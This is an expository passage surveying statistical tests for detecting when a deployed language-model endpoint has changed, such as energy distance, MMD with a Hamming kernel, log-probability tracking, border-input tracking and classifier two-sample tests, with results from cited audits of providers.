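Deciding whether anything changed takes a statistical test as well as a distance. In *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025) draw k responses under the old conditions and k under the new ones. They compute the cosine similarity of every pair of old responses, and of every old response with every new one. If nothing has changed, the two lists of similarities should look alike. The score is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the lists, which averages the KL divergence of each from their even mixture. They get the p-value from a permutation test that reshuffles the responses rather than the similarities.

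The method reduces hundreds of coordinates to one number per pair, which makes it easy to use with small samples. But it never compares the new responses with each other, so it can miss a loss of variety. Suppose a model uses a river metaphor half the time and a weaver metaphor half the time, and after an update it uses only the river. Two old responses share a metaphor half the time, and so do an old and a new response. The two sets of distances therefore look the same, and the score is close to zero even though the model has stopped using one of its two metaphors. Energy distance includes the missing comparison and comes to d/2 here, where d is the distance between the two metaphors. Repeating the test with the old and new responses swapped would also reveal the change.

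Rauba and colleagues mostly changed the prompt rather than the model. They asked a healthcare question with and without an instruction such as "Act as a doctor" or "Act as a comedian." With GPT-4, none of the four medical roles made a significant difference. Of the four other roles, the comedian and the reviewer for a machine learning conference did, but the child and the robot from the future did not. The non-significant scores were mostly around 0.2, so a score of 0.2 on this scale is not evidence of drift.

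When they repeated the experiment with other distances, the choice of distance mattered more than they suggest by calling the significance decisions consistent. The default score was significant for two of the eight roles, and energy distance was significant for all eight. This isn't necessarily a fault of energy distance, because adding "Act as a doctor" changes the prompt and probably changes the output distribution a little. In the version that uses cosines, the energy distance was only 0.01 for the doctor, compared with 0.14 for the child.

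Rauba and colleagues also compared eight other models with GPT-4, and only two differed significantly from it. GPT-2 was not one of them (p = 0.10). GPT-2 dates from 2019 and often can't stay on topic for a paragraph, so a test that fails to distinguish it from GPT-4 has low power, at least with that prompt and sample size. They present such results as a measure of alignment between models, but a test with so little power provides only weak evidence of alignment.

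Stability Monitor, the system of 800 short requests that Leshin and colleagues described in March 2026, uses energy distance on live endpoints. A fingerprint is the set of embedded responses from one round. The monitor compares two fingerprints by computing the energy distance for each prompt and adding up the results. The permutation test also shuffles responses only within each prompt.

To validate it, they hosted models themselves, took fingerprints every hour, and changed one thing at a time:

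| Change | Example | Fingerprints until detection |
|---|---|---|
| Model family | Qwen to Llama | 1 |
| Model version | Qwen2.5-0.5B to Qwen3-0.6B | 1 |
| Serving software | vLLM to Transformers | 1 |
| Quantization | Qwen2.5-14B, 16-bit to 8-bit | 1 |
| Temperature | 0.7 to 0.6 | 18 |

The monitor recorded exactly one change each time. Impressively, it needed only a few tokens per response to detect 8-bit quantization, which many users would never notice. It was slower to detect the temperature change because that change has little effect on token probabilities. A token with a 60% chance against a single rival at temperature 1 has a 64.1% chance at 0.7 and a 66.3% chance at 0.6. This shift of 2.2 percentage points gives an energy distance of only about 0.001d. The monitor therefore had to accumulate evidence over successive fingerprints, which took 18 hours and 14,400 requests.

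Leshin and colleagues then monitored Kimi K2, an open-weight model from Moonshot, at several providers. In November 2025, nearly every fingerprint of DeepInfra's endpoint triggered a change event, while Moonshot's own endpoint triggered none. In December the monitor flagged a change at a third provider, Parasail. This case is the most convincing because Parasail's staff confirmed that a machine had failed and that they had switched to a different hardware provider. Over two days in late November, the fingerprints of each provider in a selected group were closer to one another than to any other provider's, so one could have identified the provider from the responses alone.

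The DeepInfra result is harder to interpret. A provider may spread requests over different machines, in which case each fingerprint samples a different mixture of them. Leshin and colleagues acknowledge that this can make it hard to tell a change from an endpoint that is always a little unstable. A customer would want to know about either, but the number of alarms doesn't show how far the responses moved. The monitor also uses responses of only a few tokens, so it cannot show whether or how the essays changed.

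### What the embedding leaves out

Energy distance is zero only if two distributions are identical, but here they are distributions of embeddings, not of texts. If the embedding discards a difference between texts, no distance computed from the embeddings can detect it. The only way to find out what a given embedding discards is to damage texts on purpose and check whether the distance changes.

Pimentel and colleagues tested cluster divergences on 5,000 human-written web texts, using half as the reference and altering the other half in various ways. Removing every "a," "an" and "the" hardly changed the divergence, and texts without these words scored closer to human writing than unaltered text from GPT-2 XL did. Cutting texts to a third of their length had a larger effect, and shuffling all the words or removing common words such as "that" and "so" had a very large one. Swapping the first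 halves of texts, so that each began as one text and ended as another, also raised the divergence noticeably.

That last result is evidence that clusters respond to an abrupt change of subject, though people sometimes cite it as evidence that they respond to the order of sentences. In *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2022) did switch sentences within a text, and list this among the errors that MAUVE failed to penalize.

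They also found that the position of an error can matter enormously. In texts of about 256 tokens, they replaced ten consecutive tokens with random ones and recomputed MAUVE with two embedding models, GPT-2 and RoBERTa:

| Place of the ten random tokens | MAUVE with GPT-2 | MAUVE with RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.961 | 0.969 |
| Start | 0.949 | 0.037 |
| Middle | 0.898 | 0.100 |
| End | 0.005 | 0.036 |

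GPT-2 processes text from left to right and attends mostly to nearby tokens, so an embedding taken from the last token mainly reflects how the text ends. If an update made a model open every response with "Great question!", a monitor using this embedding would probably miss the change.

Pillutla and colleagues had reported that MAUVE was robust to the choice of embedding, because it ranked their models and sampling methods almost identically with GPT-2 and RoBERTa embeddings (a rank correlation of 0.993). Both findings can be true, because sampling methods and model sizes affect a text throughout, so almost any embedding will reflect them. An update to a deployed model may alter only the greeting or the closing disclaimer, and then the choice of embedding can determine whether the score changes at all.

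Mean pooling gives every position some weight, but two texts whose tokens have the same average get the same embedding, however different they are otherwise. Kornhardt and colleagues also found that MAUVE with mean pooling fell almost to zero once a meaningless token made up 10% of a text, so it could no longer separate moderate damage from severe damage. Their alternative, SOL, keeps every token's list, treats each text as a small cloud of points, and compares the two collections of clouds. Two samples of real web text scored 2.1 on SOL, and a sample from a small language model scored 22.2 against real text. SOL also rose sharply as they replaced more of a sample with copies of a single text, a failure that improves the score on some common measures. SOL looks like an improvement, but they recommend 5,000 texts per side, which is a lot to buy from an endpoint every day.

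Some embedding models cut off long texts. *ACTG-ARL* (2025) lists the default limits it found for five popular embedding models in earlier work on synthetic text. Four cut texts off after 128 or 256 tokens, and one after 75. A monitor that uses one of these models with default settings cannot detect a change on the second page of a response. *ACTG-ARL* also found that weaker embedding models gave the same synthetic texts higher MAUVE scores than a stronger one did, so a poor embedding can make a drifted model look stable.

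Other embeddings are very sensitive to length, which the user may not care about. *GEMCo* (2026) split a set of real counselling messages at the median length and computed MAUVE between the short half and the long half. The score was 0.06, close to the bottom of the scale, although all the messages came from the same source. If an update makes a model wordier, a score like this may show a huge drift even when the advice is the same. Comparing old and new responses of similar length would help separate changes in advice from changes in length.

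Rauba and colleagues tested the choice of embedding by repeating their role experiment with four embedding models. Three of the eight roles made a significant difference with OpenAI's ada-002, but all eight did with each of the other models. The ranking of the roles also depended on the model. The robot role moved the responses more than the doctor role according to ada-002 (0.26 against 0.21), but less according to another model, Jasper (0.04 against 0.07). The child role had the largest effect with all four models, so large shifts seem fairly robust to the choice of embedding, unlike small ones.

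The sharpest disagreement comes from Cao, Go and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Flattening in LLM-Generated Text*, who compared how the writing of people and models moves over the years. They collected 6,086 abstracts, blog posts and news articles by 412 people. For each document, they had three models write a counterpart with the same topic keywords and length. Then they averaged each writer's documents by year and added up the distances from one year's average to the next. They did this once with a sentence embedding of 384 numbers, and once with TF-IDF, which counts words and gives more weight to those that are rare in other documents (here reduced to ten numbers). The table gives the share of people whose writing moved more than the model's:

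| Model | Sentence embedding | Weighted word counts |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 83% | 33% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 85% | 20% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 75% | 31% |

So people drift more than models when measured with sentence embeddings, but less when measured by word counts. Cao and colleagues conclude that models vary their wording while staying in much the same semantic region. That is plausible, and if it is right, both columns are correct because they measure different things. Whether a headline could report that "models drift less than people" would then depend on which measure the researcher had picked.

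Calling either column drift raises another problem. The models were frozen, so only the prompts and the random draws changed from year to year. The yearly averages also rest on very few texts. The academic part of the data has 500 abstracts from 100 authors over five years, so each yearly average is a single abstract. Two abstracts by the same person will be some distance apart even if that person's style never changes, and someone who writes about varied subjects will appear to drift more. Cao and colleagues gave each model the same number of documents as its human counterpart, which makes the comparison fair, but they report no noise floor. Without one, the larger human distances in the first column could reflect change over the years or just more variety between documents.

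## Can tests on words and token probabilities show that a model changed?

An embedding can discard the very difference a customer cares about. One way around this is to compare the responses word by word. That takes a rule for how similar two responses are, which statisticians call a kernel and write k(y, y′), and a way to turn such similarities into a distance between two output distributions. A common choice for the second step is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

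MMD = E k(old, old′) + E k(new, new′) − 2E k(old, new)

The formula is that of energy distance with similarities in place of distances. As there, E is an average over all possible draws, a prime marks a second, independent response from the same model, and the result is 0 if nothing has changed. (Many papers call this quantity the squared MMD.)

### A kernel that counts matching words

In Model Equality Testing, Gao and colleagues tested Llama endpoints using the Hamming kernel, which counts the positions at which two responses have the same token. The table applies this kernel to invented three-word responses, treating each word as one token. The three middle columns give the average number of matching positions.

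| Old responses | New responses | Old with old | New with new | Old with new | MMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half "Time is money," half "Time is short" | All "Time is money" | 2.5 | 3 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Half "Cats chase dogs," half "Dogs chase cats" | Half "Cats chase cats," half "Dogs chase dogs" | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| All "Time is money" | All "Well, time is" (cut off after three words) | 3 | 3 | 0 | 6 |

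In the second row, the update replaces every old sentence, but the MMD is 0 because cats and dogs are each as likely as before to come first or last. With the Hamming kernel, the MMD depends only on how often each word appears at each position, not on which words appear together. In the third row, a single added word shifts all the others, and the MMD reaches its maximum. This test would therefore easily detect a new habit of opening with "Great question!", which an embedding taken from the last token would probably miss.

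Two other kernels that Gao and colleagues tried don't have this blind spot. One returns 1 if two responses are identical and 0 otherwise, but in a small sample of long texts no two are identical, so it returns 0 for every pair. The other counts every run of tokens that two texts share, which is slow to compute. In their trials, the Hamming kernel reached the highest power with the fewest samples.

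### Model Equality Testing in trials and on live endpoints

To measure the test's power, Gao and colleagues altered five models by quantizing them to 4 or 8 bits, running them at 16-bit instead of 32-bit precision, or adding a watermark, a hidden pattern in word choice that lets a provider recognize its own text. The prompts were 25 snippets of 100 characters from Wikipedia in five languages, and the models continued each one for up to 50 tokens. With 250 responses from each version, or about 10 per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4% at the 0.05 level.

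The test had much less power to detect the change from 32 to 16 bits, which arguably matters little because 16 bits is a commonly accepted precision for serving models. Fine-tuning was easier to detect. After one pass over 1,000 training examples, the power was above 50%, even when the examples were code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. The test detected a swap to a model from another family every time, and a swap between two Llama models about three times in four.

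The researchers failed a live endpoint only if its text differed from that of Meta's weights at both precisions. All of Perplexity's endpoints failed, while all those of Azure, DeepInfra and Together passed. (The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together.) Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B had an MMD of 0.03 from the original, on a scale where each text has a similarity of 1 with itself. GPT-3.5 Turbo, another company's model, was also 0.03 from the original. In the paper's printed samples, three continuations from Perplexity all give the same publisher and year for a book, while those from Meta's weights vary. A lower temperature than requested would have this effect, but the test can't confirm the cause.

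The result also depended on the prompts. More endpoints failed on coding problems and general instructions than on Wikipedia snippets. On the coding problems, where Gao and colleagues could also check accuracy, larger distances went with larger differences in accuracy, but only moderately (R² = 0.392, meaning distance accounted for about 39% of the variation). Some pairs were far apart but about equally accurate because both failed nearly every problem in different ways. In one such pair, Perplexity's endpoint wrote incorrect code and a 4-bit version of the same Llama model wrote nonsense full of exclamation marks.

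Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) got much weaker results in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* with the same kernel, response length and kind of prompt. When they quantized smaller models to 8 bits, the test's power stayed below 0.2 and was usually close to 0.05, about the same as a test that rejects at random 5% of the time. The power was higher for 70-billion-parameter models, at least when every response came from the quantized version. Part of the disagreement is probably because the 77.4% is an average that also covers watermarks and 4-bit quantization, which tend to alter the text more.

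Cai and colleagues also trained classifiers to tell 8-bit models from the originals, using 10,000 responses from each version. Accuracy ranged from 48.7% to 51.7%, so a single response apparently contains almost no trace of the change. A statistical test can still detect the change by adding up tiny differences over enough responses.

Their other objection is that honest deployments of one model can be far apart. They report large distances even for a reputable provider such as Together, which they attribute to differences in serving software, and conclude that one cannot fully trust the test. But if the serving software changes the output distribution, the hypothesis that Gao and colleagues test is false, and rejecting it is correct. A rejection is therefore good evidence that the text differs, but much weaker evidence that anyone cheated.

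### Getting more from each response

If the baseline's weights are public, an auditor can use them to score the endpoint's text. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in which the baseline model ranks all possible tokens by probability at each position, and a response's score is the average logarithm of its tokens' ranks. For each prompt, the auditor gets one response from the endpoint and many from a local copy of the baseline, and notes where the endpoint's score falls among the baseline's scores. If the models are identical, every place is equally likely, so over many prompts the places should be spread evenly. The auditor checks this with a standard test (Cramér–von Mises).

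Zhu and colleagues found that this test had more power than the Hamming MMD to detect quantization, fine-tuning, hidden system prompts and complete model swaps. It requires only one request per prompt, and the prompts can be ordinary user messages, which a dishonest provider would find hard to recognize as tests. But it cannot check GPT or Claude models because their weights are not public.

For closed models, an auditor can instead restrict the possible answers. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) ask a model to choose from a short list of letters, numbers or colors. Models choose some options more often than others, and these options differ between models. The auditor asks five such questions 50 times each and compares the counts with 1,000 stored answers per question from the official endpoint. For each question, a chi-squared test adds up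 the squared differences between the observed and expected counts, each divided by the expected count.

The method then combines the five p-values so that one very small value can decide the outcome. If four questions have a p-value of 0.5 and the fifth has 0.001, the combined p-value is about 0.005. Miao and colleagues tested 16 models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. For the four they studied most closely, the verdict was right more than 99.5% of the time, and an audit cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents.

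These were swaps between different models, though, which are much easier to detect than quantization. The test is also very sensitive to settings. When an endpoint served the right model with a minor change, such as a neutral system prompt or a shorter output limit, the test rejected it in up to 31% of audits for Claude Sonnet 5.5, and often for the other three models. With larger changes, such as a persona in the system prompt, it rejected GPT-6 Sol every time.

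### Measuring distance with log probabilities

All of these tests have to overcome the randomness of sampling. Anyone who can see the probabilities that two models assign to the same text can remove much of that noise. The natural measure is then the KL divergence between the full output distributions. For one prompt x it is

KL(P‖Q) = E [log P(y|x) − log Q(y|x)], with y drawn from P

One estimates the KL divergence by drawing responses from P, adding up the log probabilities of each response's tokens under both models, subtracting the new model's sum from P's, and averaging the differences. For the metaphor model that went from 90% rivers and 10% weavers to half of each, a river response contributes log(0.9/0.5) = 0.59 and a weaver response log(0.1/0.5) = −1.61. The true divergence is 0.9 × 0.59 − 0.1 × 1.61 = 0.37. (In the other direction, from new to old, it is 0.51.) But a batch of five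 responses with two weavers gives an estimate of −0.29, even though a KL divergence can never be negative.

Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, reduce this noise by using the probabilities both models assign to every token in the vocabulary, not only to the one drawn. At each position in a sampled response, they compute the exact KL divergence between the two next-token distributions, then add up the results over the response. The estimate is right on average, is never negative, and varies no more than the simple one. In the metaphor example, where the divergence depends on one word, a single response gives exactly 0.37.

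One test of the method compared GPT-2 before and after fine-tuning to write positive film reviews. The divergence was 6.76. With one response per prompt, the method reduced the standard deviation of the estimate from 0.16 to 0.11, so it needs about half as many responses for the same precision. A popular alternative that also avoids negative values did badly because a few rare responses had enormous weight. Its estimates averaged 6.28, with a standard deviation of 2.54.

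A developer comparing two versions of its own model has all the probabilities needed to calculate the KL divergence, but a customer usually doesn't, because endpoints that return log probabilities at all tend to give only those of the top few tokens. The KL divergence is also an average, so a drastic change in a rare kind of response hardly affects it. This is one reason a small value doesn't rule out harmful behavior.

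### Log Probability Tracking

The log probabilities of the top few tokens are enough to detect that something changed. In Log Probability Tracking, Chauvin and colleagues send an endpoint the single letter "x" and ask for one token of output, along with the log probabilities of the 5 to 20 most likely tokens. Sampling doesn't affect these values, but rounding errors make them vary slightly between requests. The researchers therefore collect an earlier and a later batch of responses, average each token's log probability within each batch, and take the mean absolute difference between the averages as the score. If "Hello" moves from −0.50 to −0.62 and "Hi" from −1.20 to −1.05, the score is (0.12 + 0.15)/2 = 0.135. A permutation test then checks whether chance could explain the difference.

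A one-letter prompt can reveal a change made for an unrelated purpose because fine-tuning and quantization usually alter nearly all of a model's weights, which shifts the probabilities a little after almost any prompt. Prompts of 33 tokens were only about one percentage point better than the single letter.

To compare methods, Chauvin and colleagues made 58 altered versions of each of five small models by fine-tuning, removing weights or adding random noise. They report the AUC, the probability that comparing the original with an altered version gives a higher score than comparing the original with itself. The AUC is 0.5 for a method that does no better than chance and 1 for a perfect method. The costs are for hourly checks at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices.

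| Method | AUC | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Log Probability Tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 | $146 |

Log Probability Tracking could detect a single step of fine-tuning on a single example. But all three methods often missed LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. In one model, a LoRA step moved the weights about 3,000 times less than an ordinary fine-tuning step.

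The team then checked 189 live endpoints every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them to open-weight models. No provider confirmed any of the changes. Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly, and xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Nobody knows how many of the 37 were real, but the threshold was strict, since the score had to exceed its recent average by at least 12 standard deviations.

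The main weakness is that the method needs the provider's cooperation. Only 23% of the endpoints the team could reach through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers, returned log probabilities. In September 2025, OpenAI also began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models accessed through OpenRouter, which makes each check more expensive.

Another way to remove sampling noise is to use the same random numbers as the provider. Karvonen and colleagues replay a response on a trusted copy of the model with the same random seed, the number that determines which tokens are sampled. If the provider ran the model correctly, more than 98% of tokens match, and 300 tokens are enough to detect 4-bit quantization almost perfectly. This method requires the model's weights and, except at temperature 0, the seed.

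### Border inputs

To detect changes in models whose endpoints return only text, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, 2026) look for "border inputs", prompts after which the two most likely next tokens are almost exactly tied. At temperature 0, these near-ties let rounding errors alter the response, and they also make it sensitive to tiny changes in the model.

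Before it computes probabilities, a model gives every token a score called a logit. If only two tokens matter and the first one's logit is higher by g, its probability at temperature T is 1/(1 + e^(−g/T)). Suppose an update raises g by just 0.01. The table shows how the first token's probability changes if the two were tied (g = 0) and if the first was already ahead (g = 1):

| Temperature | Tied tokens | One token ahead |
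|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% → 50.25% | 73.1% → 73.3% |
| 0.1 | 50% → 52.5% | 99.995% → 99.996% |
| 0.01 | 50% → 73.1% | 100% → 100% |
| 0.001 | 50% → 99.995% | 100% → 100% |

Lowering the temperature T toward 0 makes the update harder to detect if one token is ahead and easier to detect if the two are tied. If p is the first token's probability and δ is a small change in g, the squared signal-to-noise ratio of one draw is p(1 − p)δ²/T². At a tie, p(1 − p) is always ¼, so the ratio grows without limit as T approaches 0. Otherwise, p(1 − p) shrinks much faster than T², and the ratio falls to 0.

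Exact ties should almost never happen in theory, but they are common in practice, probably because computers round the logits and because batching makes them fluctuate. The method, called B3IT (Black-Box Border Input Tracking), works as follows:

1. Send many very short prompts to the endpoint, three times each, at temperature 0 or the lowest setting available.
2. Keep the prompts that produced more than one first token. These are the border inputs.
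3. Choose five of them and send each 50 times, to record how often each token comes first.
4. At every later check, send each of the five prompts three times. Compute the total variation distance between the new tokens and the recorded ones for each prompt, and average the five distances.

Three draws from a single prompt are too few to show reliably that a model changed. When two tokens are equally likely, all three draws match a quarter of the time (2 × ½³), which looks the same as an update breaking the tie. A monitor with one prompt would therefore raise a false alarm in about a quarter of its checks. With five prompts, the draws would match on every prompt by chance only about once in 1,000 checks. In the team's trials, five prompts with ten draws each also did better than one prompt with 50.

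On altered versions of nine small models, B3IT had an AUC of 0.9, and hourly checks cost $2.20 a year, again at GPT-4.1's prices. The next-best method that uses only text, Model Equality Testing at temperature 0, reached 0.61 at about the same cost and 0.88 at $67 a year. When the change was a single step of fine-tuning, B3IT's AUC was 0.87, even though it uses only 15 tokens per check.

Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 53 commercial endpoints once a day for 23 days. They counted a change only if the average distance stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above 0.5 for at least four more. They found eight changes. One matches an entry in the provider's changelog. On January 29, 2026, Together began redirecting requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion parameters. The changelog may also help explain two of the other changes. Both involved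 a DeepSeek model that Together had redirected a few days earlier, but other companies ran those two endpoints.

A wider search found border inputs for 78% of 131 endpoints. The method failed on two endpoints because they hide the model's reasoning, which includes the first token the model writes. Border inputs rarely carry over from one model to another, so each model needs its own search, but a search costs less than a cent per endpoint.

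### Tests on agents' tool choices

Many models now work as agents that call software tools, such as a calendar or a search engine, to carry out a task. Some endpoints return the tool call without any text. For such cases, *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives a model a neutral request, such as scheduling a meeting, and several tools that would do the job equally well. It repeats each of 20 such situations 50 times, with the tools in random order, and counts which tool the model picks. Its kernel is 1 if two responses come from the same situation and choose the same tool, and 0 otherwise. The MMD then reduces to a sum of squared differences between the old and new shares of each tool, and a permutation test sets the threshold.

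The September 2026 paper reports that the tool test told apart all 630 pairs among 36 small open-weight models and never rejected a model compared with itself. Model Equality Testing did as well, so this result alone is no reason to switch. The two methods differ when a system prompt is added. Wang and colleagues kept the weights of five models fixed and added one of three system prompts: a single space, "You are a helpful assistant," or a customer-service instruction of about 50 tokens. The tool test rejected in 1 of the 15 cases (7%), Model Equality Testing in 10 (67%) and the rank-based test of Zhu and colleagues in 8 (53%). With only the single space added, Model Equality Testing rejected three of the five models.

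Wang and colleagues count all of these rejections as false positives because the weights were the same, but a customer whose assistant has turned curt because of a new system prompt would want the test to flag the change. This matters in practice because 44% of the 75 OpenRouter endpoints they scanned processed a different number of prompt tokens than the model's official format would produce, in some cases because of a hidden system prompt. The tool test is robust because it ignores the text, so it would also miss an update that changed the model's writing but not its choice of tools. Its percentages are also rough because they are based on 15 cases.

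The results on nine live endpoints are hard to interpret for the same reason. The tool test accepted seven of them, the rank-based test accepted two, and Model Equality Testing accepted only one. Nobody outside the providers knows what those endpoints were running, so we can't tell which test was right. The tests may also measure different things, in which case all three could be right.

### From detecting a change to knowing what it means

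None of these tests shows what a change means for users, because an alarm alone doesn't distinguish a harmless change from a new model. Log Probability Tracking flagged one endpoint where the tokens changed but the probabilities stayed the same, which Chauvin and colleagues attributed to a superficial change in how the software splits text into tokens. The Mistral endpoint that B3IT flagged had switched to a model twice the size.

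Even if the auditor knows what caused a change, its effect can vary. When Cai and colleagues quantized Llama 3 70B to 8 bits, its accuracy on a broad test of knowledge fell from 78.2% to 77.8%, which few users would notice. Quantizing the 8-billion-parameter version in the same way lowered its score on a set of mathematics problems from 20.4% to 15.2%. A user of the smaller model might well care about that drop, but a p-value for the change in the model's text would not show it.

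The most sensitive tests examine only the first token after a meaningless prompt, so what they measure is also the furthest from what users read. Chauvin and colleagues therefore suggest running their cheap test often and using its alarms to decide when to run a fuller evaluation of the model's behavior.

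## What can be learned by scoring responses with classifiers?

A classifier is a program that sorts texts into categories, usually after training on labeled examples. It can help measure drift in two ways. The first is to train a new classifier to tell the baseline's responses from the current ones, and use its accuracy as a measure of how much they differ. This can detect almost any difference in the text but reveals little about what the difference is. The second is to take an existing classifier for a single trait, such as toxicity, and compare its scores for old and new responses. The change in scores is easy to interpret but measures only that trait.

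### Training a classifier to tell old from new

Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, describe how to turn the first idea into a statistical test:

1. Label the old responses 0 and the new ones 1, with equal numbers of each.
2. Shuffle them and set some aside for testing.
3. Train a classifier on the rest.
4. Measure its accuracy on the held-out responses.
5. Compare that accuracy with what guessing would achieve.

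If nothing has changed, the classifier's accuracy should be near 50%, with a standard error of 0.5/√n for n held-out responses. For 200 responses, the standard error is 3.5 percentage points, so an accuracy of 57% is about two standard errors above chance (p ≈ 0.03). By Lopez-Paz and Oquab's formula for power, a classifier with a true accuracy of 57% would reach significance at the 0.05 level 63% of the time with 200 held-out responses. Reaching 80% power would require about 310 responses, or about 3,900 if the true accuracy were only 52%.

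With equal numbers of old and new responses, the best possible classifier has an accuracy of one half plus half the total variation distance. For the metaphor model that went from 90% rivers to 50%, the distance is 0.4, so the best accuracy is 70%. The best rule is to call every river old and every weaver new, which is right for 90% of the old responses and 50% of the new ones. A real classifier may be much less accurate than the best one, so low accuracy can mean either that little has changed or that the classifier is weak.

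*Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) lists two drawbacks of the method. Responses used to train the classifier cannot be reused in the test, and the test loses power because it only counts right and wrong classifications. A response that the classifier gives a 51% probability of being new counts the same as one it gives 99%. *Methods for Quantifying Dataset Similarity* (2023) describes an older approach by the statistician Jerome Friedman that keeps these probabilities and compares them between the two groups with an ordinary test for single numbers.

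Both versions should answer the same prompts, or the classifier may just learn which topics each version was asked about. All responses to a given prompt should go in either the training set or the test set, not both. Otherwise the classifier can memorize that the old model named the hero of one story Elara and the new one named her Mira. That difference is real, but it isn't evidence of how the model answers other prompts.

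Mixing prompts can also distort the result when the model hasn't changed. Suppose the model gives the same response to a prompt before and after the supposed update, and the old copy is in the training set and the new copy is in the test set. A classifier that has memorized the old copy will wrongly label the new one as old. Over many prompts, these errors would push the accuracy below 50%, and the formula for the standard error would no longer apply.

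### What makes models easy to tell apart

The best-known experiment of this kind compares different models rather than versions of one model. For *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected 11,000 responses from each model. They further trained an embedding model as the classifier, using 10,000 of each model's responses, and tested it on the remaining 1,000.

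| Task | Accuracy | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Five chat models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3) | 97.1% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5 7B before and after its training as an assistant | 96.8% | 50% |
| Four sizes of Qwen2.5 | 59.8% | 25% |
| One Llama model with five temperatures | 37.9% | 20% |
| One Llama model with two sampling methods | 50.0–59.6% | 50% |

The classifiers also worked on new kinds of prompts. Sun and colleagues trained one on mostly synthetic conversations with four open-weight models. Its accuracy was 96.3% on prompts of the same kind and 92.4% on prompts from real users.

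Sun and colleagues describe the results for sampling methods as only slightly better than chance. That is true of the classifier's accuracy on a single response, but if they held out 1,000 responses per method, as in their main experiments, 59.6% is more than eight standard errors above chance. Changes in sampling are still hard for the classifier to detect, because it reads each response on its own and a lower temperature mostly reduces the variety among responses to one prompt.

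To find out what the classifiers relied on, Sun and colleagues altered the responses of the five chat models and trained a new classifier on each altered set:

| Alteration | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 97.1% |
| Punctuation and formatting removed | 95.1% |
| Words also shuffled | 88.9% |
| Letters shuffled instead of words | 39.1% |
| Only formatting kept, such as headings and bullet points | 73.1% |
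| Paraphrased by another model | 91.4% |
| Translated into Chinese | 91.8% |
| Summarized in one paragraph | 58.1% |

A classifier could still identify which model wrote a response almost nine times in ten after the words were shuffled, even though the shuffled text no longer formed an argument. A simple classifier that used only the frequencies of words and word pairs reached 85.5% accuracy. Phrases typical of ChatGPT included "certainly" and "such as," and phrases typical of Claude included "according to" and "based on." A classifier can therefore separate two versions almost perfectly when only their wording differs, so high accuracy alone is not evidence that the advice or the facts have changed.

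Sun and colleagues argue that the models' responses also differ in meaning, because a classifier could still easily tell them apart after paraphrasing or translation. This is plausible, but a paraphrase also preserves the order of the points and much of the layout. In *Every Model Leaves a Trace* (2026), Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues had a language model paraphrase responses from eight model families, then also removed the formatting, capital letters, punctuation, and first and last words. The classifier's accuracy fell from 81.4% to 55.9%, still far above the 12.5% expected from guessing.

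### Successive versions of one model

Modarres and colleagues also compared models from the same family, which is closer to the problem of drift. Each model answered 799 open-ended prompts at temperature 1, and each split kept all responses to the same prompt on one side. The classifier used word choice, grammar, an embedding and 25 counts, such as the number of words, headings and commas.

| Models compared | All features | Plain counts only |
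|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash and its 0731 version | 66.7% | 58.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4% | 60.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.1 70B | 61.4% | 55.4% |

Chance accuracy is 50% in each row. An appendix gives 63.8% instead of 66.4% for the second pair, so gaps of two or three points between rows mean little. The classifier's 66.7% accuracy on the DeepSeek pair, over about 1,600 responses, is roughly 13 standard errors above chance, so the change is clearly real. Sun and colleagues' accuracies are higher partly because they had more than ten times as many training examples, so accuracy can't be used to compare the size of changes across studies.

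Pairing by prompt also helps classifiers. When Modarres and colleagues subtracted the average embedding of both models' responses to the same prompt, accuracy rose to 72.7% for the DeepSeek pair and 73.3% for the Llama 70B pair. They treat this as a diagnostic because someone trying to identify which model wrote a given text has no matching responses from the other models. The method is well suited to monitoring drift, where a probe set supplies those matching responses.

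Classifier accuracy depends heavily on the kind of prompt. With eight families, accuracy was 95.3% on requests for arguments or advice but only 35.9% on requests to rewrite a given passage, where the model has less freedom. A probe set of rewriting tasks would probably miss many changes that show up in advice.

A monitor that only compares each version of a model with the one before it could miss a large cumulative change. Modarres and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model and applied the change at increasing strengths. Most neighboring strengths were nearly impossible to tell apart, but the difference from the original model grew steadily.

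Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who's Behind the Text?*, provide less direct evidence from newer models. They trained Sun and colleagues' type of classifier to recognize five model families from one version of each, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6. The classifier was right on 99.6% of new texts from those versions, but on only 72.0% of texts from three later versions of each family, such as GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.7. With the versions unchanged, new subjects and a different system prompt lowered accuracy only to 95.0%. The families' writing evidently changed a lot between versions, but some of the later models also differed in size, so not all of this change is drift in the ordinary sense.

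### Behavior scores and plain counts

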